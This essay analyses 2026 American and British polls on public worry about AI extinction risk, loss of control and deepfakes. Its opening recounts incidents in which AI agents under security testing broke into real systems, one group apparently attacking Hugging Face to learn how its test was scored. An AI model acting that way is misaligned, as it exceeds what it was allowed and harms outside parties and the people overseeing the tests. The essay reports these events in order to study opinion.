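In July, agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

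Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

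These incidents fit only part of the definition of loss of control. The companies hadn't intended the break-ins, but they seem to have been able to stop the agents once they found out. Still, the reports gave people real examples of AI doing something its makers didn't want.

In September, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic accused the company of "gambling with our lives", as Landymore (2026) recounts in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Around September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea.

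President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). On September 29, he met AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

All the September polls described below came after both the break-ins and the first warnings, so they can't show which affected opinion more.

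### The polls from mid-September to mid-October

The quickest poll was Politico's, for which Public First, a London company, questioned 2,064 American adults online on September 13–15, within days of Amodei's essay. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. According to Landymore, 22% saw a very small risk or none.

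The 17% who chose "almost certain" may not all have meant that humanity is almost certainly doomed. Some could have meant that the *risk* almost certainly exists, and others may have clicked an answer without thinking. Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to choose "almost certain", although they differed on whether the risk was at least moderate (70% to 60%). Careless answers would be equally common in both groups, but sincere pessimism could be too.

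On September 18, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This question is closer to loss of control than questions about extinction are, because it is about AI acting on its own and includes harm short of extinction.

An Economist/YouGov poll on September 18–21 asked how serious the risks of AI were. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call them very serious. The party figures given earlier imply that about 42% of the public gave that answer, if each party's share of the public was the same as in YouGov's spring survey. The question didn't specify which risks, so respondents may have been thinking of job losses and deepfakes as well as rogue agents.

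In a Reuters/Ipsos poll released on September 22, 73% of adults felt that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society (International Business Times, *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*, 2026). This result reflects opinions of the companies as much as of the technology.

From September 24 to 28, AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers. Only about half wanted it to prioritize promoting innovation, and slightly fewer wanted it to prioritize competing with China.

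Hardly anyone would want AI outside human control, so the eight in ten probably include many people who aren't especially worried. The comparison with the other items is more informative. The public gave much less weight to competition with China than to human control, and Trump's main argument against slowing down was that China would gain an advantage.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was job losses, including the loss of his own job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *Terminator*, which he said people relate to. A survey question that let him pick only one worry would have recorded only the one about jobs.

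In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a poll published on September 30, 2026, Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

The last large poll in this group, for ABC News and the Washington Post, surveyed 2,545 adults from a probability panel on October 9–13. Ipsos (2026), which ran the poll, gives a margin of error of 2 points for the full sample. ABC News reports that 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

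The summer's break-ins may not explain why hacking ranked first. "AI hacking" also covers criminals who use AI, and the worry was already common a year earlier, when 85% of adults in a Verasight survey were at least somewhat concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks.

### Why 73% in one poll and 33% in another

Four polls in 2026 asked about human extinction or something close to it, and their headline figures differ by as much as 40 points.

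| Poll | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March 31 – April 2 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, September 13–15 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, 37% significant or almost certain |
| Quinnipiac, September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
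| ABC News, October 9–13 | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |

Most of the 28-point difference between the YouGov and Quinnipiac figures, which are six months apart, must come from the questions rather than from growing concern. YouGov asks about AI *causing* the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten" survival. A person can agree that something might become a threat while expecting people to deal with it.

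The polls also used different methods. Quinnipiac's interviewers call people by telephone, and only about 2% gave no answer to the survival question, while 18% weren't sure in YouGov's online survey. Excluding people without an opinion narrows the gap from 28 points to about 20.

A real rise could explain only a little of the gap. Even the higher of the two rough September estimates for YouGov's own question is 52%, just 7 points above its spring figure.

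The polls agree much more closely on the stricter answers. In Politico's poll, 37% called the risk significant or almost certain, and 33% of ABC News's respondents called it high. So roughly a third of Americans seem to have thought the danger was serious, while another third or so thought it was worth some concern. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, treats Quinnipiac's 73% as the share who believe there is a risk. That is probably right, but many of them could think the risk is very small.

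A March release with the same title, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives another reason for caution. It reports that 38% of adults were very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned about AI in general. In September, the share who were very concerned about human survival was also 38%. The match could be a coincidence, but many respondents may have given their overall opinion of AI whichever danger the interviewer mentioned.

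### Which answers had changed?

Few of the autumn poll questions have earlier results for comparison, so most cannot show whether worry changed. Quinnipiac's question about survival was new, as was the one asking people to choose between misuse and autonomous agents. Reports of the Politico and ABC News polls give no earlier figures for their questions about human extinction, and neither does AP-NORC's report on government priorities. The high figures in these polls are equally consistent with a sharp rise in worry and with people having felt this way for years.

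Two national questions do have earlier readings, and a third comparison is possible between two different pollsters.

| Question | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |
| AI is developing too quickly (YouGov, then AP-NORC) | 63% (July 2026) | 64% |

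Quinnipiac's figure fell by 2 points between March and September. The March poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September margin was the same, the margin on the difference is about 4.7 points. That puts the true change between a fall of 6.7 points and a rise of 2.7, so a large rise is very unlikely.

But this question is about people's "day-to-day lives". A break-in at a website for software developers doesn't affect most people's daily lives, and someone could become frightened of rogue agents while still finding a chatbot useful for recipes. The flat result is therefore evidence that the public didn't broadly turn against AI in the autumn, but it is much weaker evidence about fear of losing control.

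The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose 3 points in a month, to its highest level since Ipsos first asked the question in March. The rise could be due to chance, depending on the samples. By the simple formula, each poll would need about 2,000 respondents for a 3-point change to exceed the margin of error, and more after allowing for weighting. The record high is not strong evidence of a real increase either. If Ipsos had asked every month from March to September and opinion had never moved, the latest of the seven readings would still be the highest about one time in seven.

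If the rise was real, the September warnings better explain its timing than the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened before the August reading. The incidents could still have contributed, because Anthropic's disclosures continued until September 9 and news coverage also continued. On September 16, The Express Tribune carried a report that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack.

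YouGov (2026) asked 1,559 adult citizens on July 25–27 about the speed of AI development and found that 63% thought it was advancing too quickly, 24% about right and 2% too slowly. Anthropic had not yet disclosed any of its incidents, and the company leaders did not call for a slowdown until seven weeks later. Two months after the YouGov poll, Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% thought so when AP-NORC asked a similar question.

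About 11% of YouGov's respondents chose none of those three answers, compared with about 1% of AP-NORC's. Among people who gave an opinion, 71% in July and 65% in September thought AI was moving too fast. Different pollsters often get different results, so this doesn't show that worry fell, but these polls show no sign of a rise among the public as a whole.

The parties may have moved apart, though. Between the two polls, the share of Democrats who thought AI was moving too fast rose from 68% to 76%, while the share among Republicans went from 56% to 54%. Each party made up only about a third of the samples, so the change among Democrats is close to what chance could produce. It does fit the responses to YouGov's extinction question, which showed concern rising among liberals but not conservatives. If Democrats became more worried while Republicans followed a president who dismissed the warnings,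 the national total could change little.

Labow reports that similar shares of Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. The parties disagreed more about how dangerous AI was. In ABC News's poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

### Opinion had soured before July

The largest change in these series came before any of the incidents. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in Quinnipiac's polls. Part of the rise came from people forming opinions, since the share without one fell from 18% to 11%. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%, and was 61% in September.

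Expectations about AI's effects on education and jobs also worsened. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, and the share who expected it to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. People could have either worry without having heard about an AI system getting out of control.

Other pollsters found some of the same movement. Gallup (2026), which conducted its interviews in May, reported that Americans' attitudes toward AI had worsened in 2026 after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. The share of negative answers to YouGov's question about AI's effects on society had risen earlier, to 47% in June 2025, and was 47% again in March 2026 (YouGov, 2026). Pew Research Center found little change in the balance of concern and excitement over the year to June 2026.

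Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, when half described themselves as worried. Worry was about as common among daily users of AI, at 48%. The Hugging Face break-in could have contributed to the rise in anger, but so could other events in the roughly 20 months between the two surveys.

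Pessimism in Quinnipiac's series rose clearly between the spring of 2025 and September 2026, but nearly all of the increase had occurred by March 2026, before the summer's incidents. Comparing only the spring of 2025 with September 2026 therefore makes it easy to overestimate the incidents' effect.

### Misuse or autonomous agents?

Quinnipiac's September poll also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion.

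The 19-point gap is too large to be due to chance. If the sample was about as large and as heavily weighted as in March, Franklin's formula for two options in the same question gives a margin of error of about 6 points. So even after a summer of news about rogue agents, more people were concerned about other people than about AI itself.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. The poll shows that more of them put misuse first, but it doesn't measure how much more they worry about it. A respondent who was terrified of both dangers but slightly more afraid of misuse would count only toward the 52% who put misuse first.

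Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, while 52% chose people's misuse of AI as their greater concern. Because these figures add up to 125%, at least 25% of respondents must have given both answers. A question about extinction is therefore a poor substitute for one about loss of control, even when there is a lot of news about agents disobeying their makers.

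The incidents are also hard to sort into Quinnipiac's two categories. OpenAI's staff had asked the agents to demonstrate hacking, and the agents then attacked a real company. One respondent might blame the autonomous agents, while another might blame a careless company and choose humans. The question's wording refers to humans *using* AI to do harm, which suggests intent, but few people answering by telephone would have examined it so closely.

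No earlier poll offered this choice, so 33% can't be judged as unusually high or not. The nearest comparison is the 2025 Civiqs survey, in which people wrote down why AI was unsafe. In that survey, 175 people were mainly concerned about malicious use for every 100 mainly concerned about autonomous AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 158 people chose misuse for every 100 who chose agents. The questions differ too much for the small difference between these ratios to be meaningful, but misuse was the more common concern both before and after the incidents.

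The result can't show whether Americans feared a rogue agent more or less than a fake video, because misuse isn't the same as deception and "harm to humanity" would be an odd way to describe most fake videos.

### Support for slowing down

The company leaders' proposal was popular, though support depended on the options each poll offered. In Politico's poll, 48% thought AI was already good enough and wanted to pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted companies to keep going because of the potential benefits. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer.

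When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of AI development, 47% of respondents wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Some of the Politico respondents who chose a pause would presumably have chosen a slowdown if that poll had offered it. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

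Support for safety was somewhat lower when the question mentioned foreign rivals. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% chose safety over keeping the United States ahead of other countries, while 23% chose the reverse. Mentioning national competition may have persuaded some people, but the two polls could have differed for other reasons.

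This support predates the autumn. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 was popular long before the break-ins, and people seem willing to agree to a slower pace whenever a pollster raises the idea.

The warnings reached an audience inclined to take them seriously. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill humanity believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet in Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results are compatible, because people may find a distrusted executive more convincing when he warns against his own product than when he praises it, or they may distrust AI leaders for continuing to build something they call dangerous.

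### The missing questions about deepfakes

The published comparisons from these weeks can't show whether the incidents changed worry about control more than worry about deception, because none measures both worries before July and again in the autumn. YouGov last asked its question about deepfakes in the spring, as far as its published results show, and AP-NORC's summer survey about information ended on August 10.

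In Quinnipiac's March poll, 56% of respondents were very or somewhat confident that they could tell a real video or recording from an AI fake, and 42% were not. Some 28% had shared a video that they later learned was made with AI. When asked about AI images and audio in political ads, 38% wanted the federal government to ban them and 45% wanted it to require disclosure. Repeating these questions in September would have shown whether opinion on fakes had changed while the news was about agents.

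Quinnipiac's September report began with findings about human survival, rogue agents, company leaders and guardrails. ABC News's list of risks in October covered hacking, jobs, decision-making, inequality and extinction, with no figure for misinformation or deepfakes. Pollsters ask about what is in the news, so a burst of news can make a worry look more prominent simply because more polls measure it, while other worries go unrecorded.

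That gap matters because the two groups of worries seem to have risen together in the spring of 2025. If they rose together again in September 2026, the likely cause would be a general loss of confidence in AI. If only worry about control rose, the incidents and warnings would be a much better explanation. The polls from that autumn fit either possibility, but they also fit little change in either worry.

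### Did the concern last?

The evidence on whether concern lasted ends in mid-October. The most recent poll in Roser's November 16 review of high-quality American surveys was the ABC News poll of October 9–13, in which 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. Opinion was still negative a month after Amodei's essay, but most surveys had also found negative opinion before the summer.

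The extinction figures also can't show whether alarm faded or lasted. The share who saw a serious risk was 37% in mid-September and 33% in October, but one poll counted people who called the risk "significant" or "almost certain", and the other counted those who called it "high". These scales are too different for a 4-point gap to show a decline. The small gap can't show that alarm lasted either, because neither pollster has a figure from before the incidents.

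The one earlier case to judge by is the pause letter of 2023. Concern about extinction in YouGov's surveys had fallen only slightly by that November and was much lower a year later, though a change of survey format may explain part of the drop. If worry follows the same course this time, a poll in November or December 2026 would be too early to catch most of the decline. But the 2026 warnings followed actual break-ins, whereas the 2023 letter was about what AI might do. People may remember the break-ins for longer, particularly if there are more of them.

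## Opinion in Britain

British polls mostly match the American pattern. Fakes are among the most common worries about AI, while the share of people who fear for humanity's survival ranges from under a fifth to three quarters, depending on the question. One British series is useful for judging how the warnings of 2023 affected opinion because it goes back to 2016, whereas YouGov's American series on extinction began only after the first of those warnings.

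### What might end humanity

In 2016, YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 5% included "robots/artificial intelligence". YouGov (2023) reports that the share was 7% in February 2022 and 17% about 15 months later. No other cause was chosen more often over that period. Even if each survey had only 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the change would be about 3 points, so chance can't explain the 10-point rise.

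AI remained well behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). Americans gave nearly the same answers when YouGov let them choose up to three causes in August 2025, with 16% choosing AI and 55% choosing nuclear war.

Worry in Britain rose around the time that the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, published a well-known warning. Its one-sentence statement of May 30, 2023, signed by leading researchers and company heads, said that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. But the later reading dates from May 2023, 15 months after February 2022, so respondents may have answered before the statement appeared or only days afterwards. ChatGPT and the pause letter had also appeared since the previous reading. With no readings in between, the series can't show which of these mattered, or whether worry rose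 suddenly or over many months.

More people named AI as a possible cause of human extinction, but people were no more likely than a year earlier to expect an extinction event in their lifetime (9–11%).

Support for preparing against AI grew more, and started growing earlier, than the belief that AI is a likely cause of extinction. The share who wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. The share who put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction rose only 2 points between 2016 and 2022. People can favor any number of contingency plans but can pick only three causes. Wanting a plan also doesn't require much worry, since 62% wanted one for meteorites.

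Fewer people mention AI when they have no list to choose from. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked respondents to write down the three causes of human extinction they considered most likely within a century. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, about half the share who had picked it from YouGov's list. But its figures for climate change (58%) and pandemics (37%) were higher than YouGov's, and it put nuclear weapons at 42%. Climate change and pandemics probably come to mind easily, whereas many people consider AI a plausible cause of extinction only once somebody suggests it. Worry about AI might also have faded between the two surveys, as it did in America by late 2024.

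### Why these questions do not make a trend

YouGov has since asked Britons about AI and humanity's survival in several other ways.

| Date | What respondents had to do | Share giving the AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2022, 2023 | Pick up to three likely causes of extinction | 5%, 7%, 17% |
| May and November 2023 | Say what AI first makes them think of | 17%, 18% (risks to humanity's survival) |
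| December 2025 | Rate their concern that AI could eventually threaten humanity | 75% (very or somewhat concerned) |

The fourfold rise in the table's last column over two years does not necessarily mean that fear of AI quadrupled, because one person could answer these questions quite differently on a single afternoon without changing their mind. For example, a nurse might think there is one chance in fifty that AI will destroy humanity. She considers nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic more likely, so AI is not in her top three. AI first makes her think of the software that plans her shifts. Asked whether she is concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, she answers "somewhat". She would count as worried only in the row for that last question.

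YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) is a one-question poll from September 10 on whether that possibility is "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who puts the chance at one in fifty could give either answer, since the event could happen but probably won't. Unlike the December question, this one doesn't measure how much the prospect troubles people.

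*UK Compass*, a report on British attitudes to AI by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. It calls this "the latest point on a line" that began with 62% support for regulation in 2023 and 72% in 2024/25. The 62% and 72% come from a tracker by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing Institute, while the 85% comes from a question that offered a choice between stronger laws and voluntary industry guidelines. *UK Compass* acknowledges the different wording and treats the agreement between studies as a sign that the finding is robust. Support for regulation probably did grow, but it is impossible to tell how much of the 13-point rise from 72% to 85% is due to the change in question.

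Two surveys asked the same question about what people first think of when they think about AI, and the answers barely changed. The Center for AI Safety's statement appeared at the end of May 2023, so most of its publicity fell between the two surveys. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports the second survey and was published in the week Britain hosted a summit on AI safety. In that survey, 50% thought first of AI's effects on everyday life, such as jobs, compared with 52% in May. The other answers also stayed about the same. Months of warnings about extinction had apparently not changed what people first thought of, even if some now took the danger more seriously.

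In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of British adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity (29% very concerned and 45% somewhat concerned). In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. The two questions were worded similarly, and the British poll came seven months before the first of the summer 2026 break-ins. Concern can therefore reach about three quarters without such news, which is another reason not to attribute the American total to the incidents. The incidents may still have made concern more intense, since a larger share of Americans were very concerned, but the two polls used different methods and the two countries may always have differed.

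### Fakes and control

The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026), Britain's official statistics agency, reports answers from 3,510 people aged 16 and over in Great Britain, collected from June 3 to 28. Asked how AI could negatively affect their lives, 81% selected difficulty in telling whether news or information is fake, 77% selected the use of their personal data without consent, and 63% selected a greater chance of cybercrime. About one in three thought AI could put their job at risk (Work Foundation, *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*). Only 7% thought AI could not affect their lives negatively.

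The agency chose its sample at random from people who had completed an earlier survey, and 40% responded. As with Pew's panel, the overall response rate is lower, because some people never answered the earlier survey. Still, the sample is much stronger than one from an opt-in panel.

Respondents could select as many effects as they liked, so the 81% includes people who find fake news a minor irritation. The question was also about effects on respondents' own lives, and the ONS gives no figure for loss of control. Fakes therefore came first among everyday harms, but the result can't show how worry about them compares with worry about a disaster for humanity.

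*UK Compass* allows a closer comparison, because YouGov collected its data in the same month as the 75% figure. Of 2,911 UK adults, 51% were extremely concerned about deepfakes and another 26% very concerned. This total of 77% is not directly comparable with the 75% concerned about a threat to humanity, because the answer scales differ. The 77% leaves out people with milder concern about deepfakes, while most of the 75% were only "somewhat" concerned. On the strongest answer of each scale, deepfakes were clearly ahead, at 51% to 29%. The gap was wider in YouGov's American survey of spring 2026, where 63% were very concerned about deepfakes and 18% about the end of the human race. The British question covered less extreme outcomes, since AI could threaten humanity without ending it.

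*UK Compass* also asked how likely people thought various outcomes were. In the American surveys, worry seemed to follow perceived likelihood, and several British results fit that pattern. Loss of privacy and the replacement of low-paid jobs scored high on both concern and likelihood, while the replacement of high-paid jobs scored low on both. But people were also highly concerned about AI-related bioweapons, nuclear control and threats to children's safety, which they thought less likely. Evidently, a danger can cause a lot of concern without seeming likely if it is bad enough, so likelihood only partly explains why deepfakes rank above catastrophes.

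The report advises on how to persuade voters about AI policy, and its authors have worked on similar research with TechEquity, the American campaign group, so they have an interest in finding strong concern. However, its result on deepfakes agrees with other British polls. In the year of Britain's 2024 general election, Public First (2024) found that fake images or videos made to damage someone's reputation were the AI risk that worried people most, although people were more familiar with the risk of unemployment. In the same poll, 72% worried that someone could use AI content to manipulate an election, close to the 78% of Americans in Elon University's survey. Many people also worry about unintended inaccuracy. In a survey between November 2025 and March 2026 by DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, 74% were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate.

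Many Britons also don't want AI to act by itself. In YouGov's December 2025 surveys, 42% distrusted AI to provide information, but 60% distrusted it to make decisions or take actions. 72% said they would never trust AI to act on their behalf without approval for each action, and 62% would never trust it to drive a vehicle without human oversight. In the ONS survey, only 4% would trust AI with decision-making in government, compared with 27% who would trust it with customer service.

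Like the American results on human oversight, those answers are only weak evidence of worry about losing control of AI. A person who refuses to let AI book a holiday may just expect it to choose a bad hotel. She may also feel safe from runaway AI because she expects people to keep approving what it does.

Some people connect the two worries. In 2026, YouGov used an AI tool to interview people, and 32% of UK participants raised misuse and harms. A man in the South East described how a fraudster could imitate a child's voice to alarm a parent, then added, "I'm also concerned about the potential loss of control." He may have meant that AI would escape its makers' control, or that nobody could stop the fraudsters.

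### Growing pessimism before the summer of 2026

The ONS has not reported an earlier figure to set beside the 81%. ONS (2025), the bulletin for August 2025, covers the benefits of AI and its use in government and transport, but not its negative effects. Two broader questions do have earlier results:

| Opinion | November 2023 | August 2024 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has more risks than benefits | 26% | 25% | – | 38% |
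| Agree that AI will benefit them | 38% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Disagree that AI will benefit them | 14% | – | 20% | 27% |

The rise in the first row is large, and the fall in "don't know" answers doesn't fully explain it. The share who didn't know fell from 10% to 5% between August 2024 and June 2026, but among people who gave an answer, the share who saw more risks than benefits still rose from 28% to 40%. A change in the survey may explain a little of the rise. Respondents first read a definition of AI with examples, and between those two surveys the ONS added self-driving vehicles to the examples. In August 2025, only 15% felt comfortable with AI in self-driving vehicles as part of public transport.

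The definition didn't change between August 2025 and June 2026, so the rise from 20% to 27% in the last row is a fairer comparison. The margin of error on that change is about 2 points by the simple formula and perhaps 3 after weighting. British opinion of AI had therefore worsened before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, as had American opinion in Quinnipiac's polls.

A separate survey by Ipsos (2026) had similar results. It found that 35% of British adults thought AI was having a positive impact on the world and 49% disagreed, compared with 42% and 41% in 2025. Ipsos published these figures on September 11, about a day before Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in an essay, so the essay can't explain them. In the same survey, 62% feared that technological progress was "destroying our lives", which was 7 points more than in 2025, double the share in 2013, and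 the most since Ipsos first asked in 1997. Much of the increase since 2013 must have come before ChatGPT, and some of it is presumably about phones and social media.

A few days later, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of warnings. The warnings may have contributed, but the headline would also fit worry that was already growing.

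The break-ins did influence what YouGov asked. YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a question from September 25, was about AI companies' ability "to control their models and prevent them from being used to hack confidential data". It combines two worries that would be better asked about separately. Someone might trust a company to keep its agents from attacking anyone on their own, but not to keep criminals from using them. If that person answers "not much", the result won't show which problem they had in mind. By late October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* emphasized concerns about privacy and trust, and reported that half of Britons used AI every week. People may have been thinking less about control by then, or YouGov may have asked about other things.

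### Britain and other countries

Britons and Americans also agree about the pace of AI. In *UK Compass*, 65% thought it was developing too fast and 2% too slowly, and YouGov's American poll of July 2026 found 63% and 2%. Worry about AI may follow different political lines in the two countries. Concern about extinction has risen among American liberals but not among conservatives, whereas worry about AI in Britain seems to be common among critics of the government on both the left and the right. *UK Compass* found that people who had left the Labour Party since the 2024 election were more concerned about AI than those who had stayed, and that many of those who left had gone to the Greens or the right-wing party Reform UK. This doesn't show that AI changed their vote, because people who have lost faith in a government may worry more about many things, including whether it can control AI.

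Britain is a fairly easy test of the American pattern because it was the third least positive country about AI's impact in the *Ipsos Global Trends* survey, and its people read many of the same news stories as Americans. The ranking of worries could be quite different in more optimistic countries such as China and India. *Global Trends* covers many countries, but its questions about technology "destroying our lives" and AI's impact on the world don't separate deception from loss of control. To compare the two worries in Asia, Africa and Latin America, pollsters there would need to ask the same people about both, with translations that keep "concerned" equally strong in each language.

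## Experiments and panels on whether news changes worry

A poll taken after an event can't show that the event changed anyone's mind, because nobody knows how the same people would have answered without it. Adding a poll from before the event helps, but other things may have changed people's answers in between. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen people something to read and comparing their answers with those of people who read something else or nothing. Experiments like this suggest that reading about an AI catastrophe makes people think one is somewhat more likely, at least straight afterwards, without making them much less concerned about misinformation. The effect of months of ordinary news is far less clear.

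### How news could change worry

Agenda-setting theory holds that news coverage influences which issues people think about, whether or not it changes their opinions. McCombs and Shaw tested this during the 1968 American presidential campaign in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, and measured how much prominence nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts gave to each. The correlation between the voters' emphasis and the media's was 0.97, close to a perfect match. They quote the scholar Bernard Cohen's earlier view that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about", even though it often fails to tell them what to think.

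The study's tables list five main issues. If the correlation of 0.97 covers only those, chance is still an unlikely explanation, because the threshold for five issues is about 0.88. But editors may have been covering what voters already cared about. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlation didn't prove their theory, and that they had compared voters as a group with the media as a group, not each voter with what that voter had read.

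Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how later researchers extended agenda-setting theory from the prominence of issues to the prominence of each issue's attributes. This matters for AI because it is one issue with many dangers. A month of stories about AI agents escaping human control might change which danger people think about without changing how often they think about AI.

News could also change how likely a danger seems. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place. But words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K third, and 105 of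 the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters.

The shortcut often works, since common things are usually easier to remember. It fails when something other than frequency, such as news coverage, makes examples memorable. An online essay, Read the Sequences' *Availability*, describes a 1978 study in which participants thought murder caused more deaths than suicide, although suicide was twice as common. They may have thought so because people talk more about murders. The theory applies less clearly to human extinction, because nobody can remember an example. People might still judge its likelihood by how easily they can imagine it, perhaps with help from a film, but the letter experiment didn't test that.

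Neither theory predicts how long an effect will last. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to domestic problems tends to follow an "issue-attention cycle". *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists its five stages. At first a problem exists without attracting much interest. The public then discovers it with alarm and becomes enthusiastic about solving it, realizes how much a solution would cost, and gradually loses interest. Finally, the problem enters what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest" (quoted in Cahn).

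The political scientist Danny Hayes applies the cycle to mass shootings in a passage from The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012). He argues that a shooting brings a surge of news coverage, which then declines unless new events keep journalists interested, and that the public's concerns move on too. Critics of Downs object that attention can last when a problem leads to new institutions. A permanent government agency for AI safety, for example, would presumably keep publishing reports after most journalists had turned to other stories.

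None of these works is about AI, but each theory suggests what should happen after a burst of AI news:

| Theory | After news of AI escaping control | After news of a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | More people name loss of control as a main danger, even if they think it no more likely | More people name deepfakes, especially during election campaigns with many such stories |
| Availability heuristic | Loss of control seems more likely, because people know of few other cases | Little changes, because people can already think of many fakes |
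| Issue-attention cycle | Interest jumps, then fades unless more incidents follow | Interest returns with each new scandal or campaign, then fades again |

The best test of agenda-setting is to ask people what comes to mind first. Britons' first associations with AI barely changed during the months of extinction warnings in 2023, which is mild evidence against the theory.

Downs's issue-attention cycle is also hard to test with most polls because it describes attention, and someone who hasn't thought about AI for months may still answer "very concerned" when a pollster mentions it. The fall and recovery in YouGov's American series on extinction looks like this cycle, but the series has so few readings that many other explanations would fit equally well.

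### Do the two worries compete?

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. If so, news about extinction should make people less concerned about misinformation and other immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total, all recruited through Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

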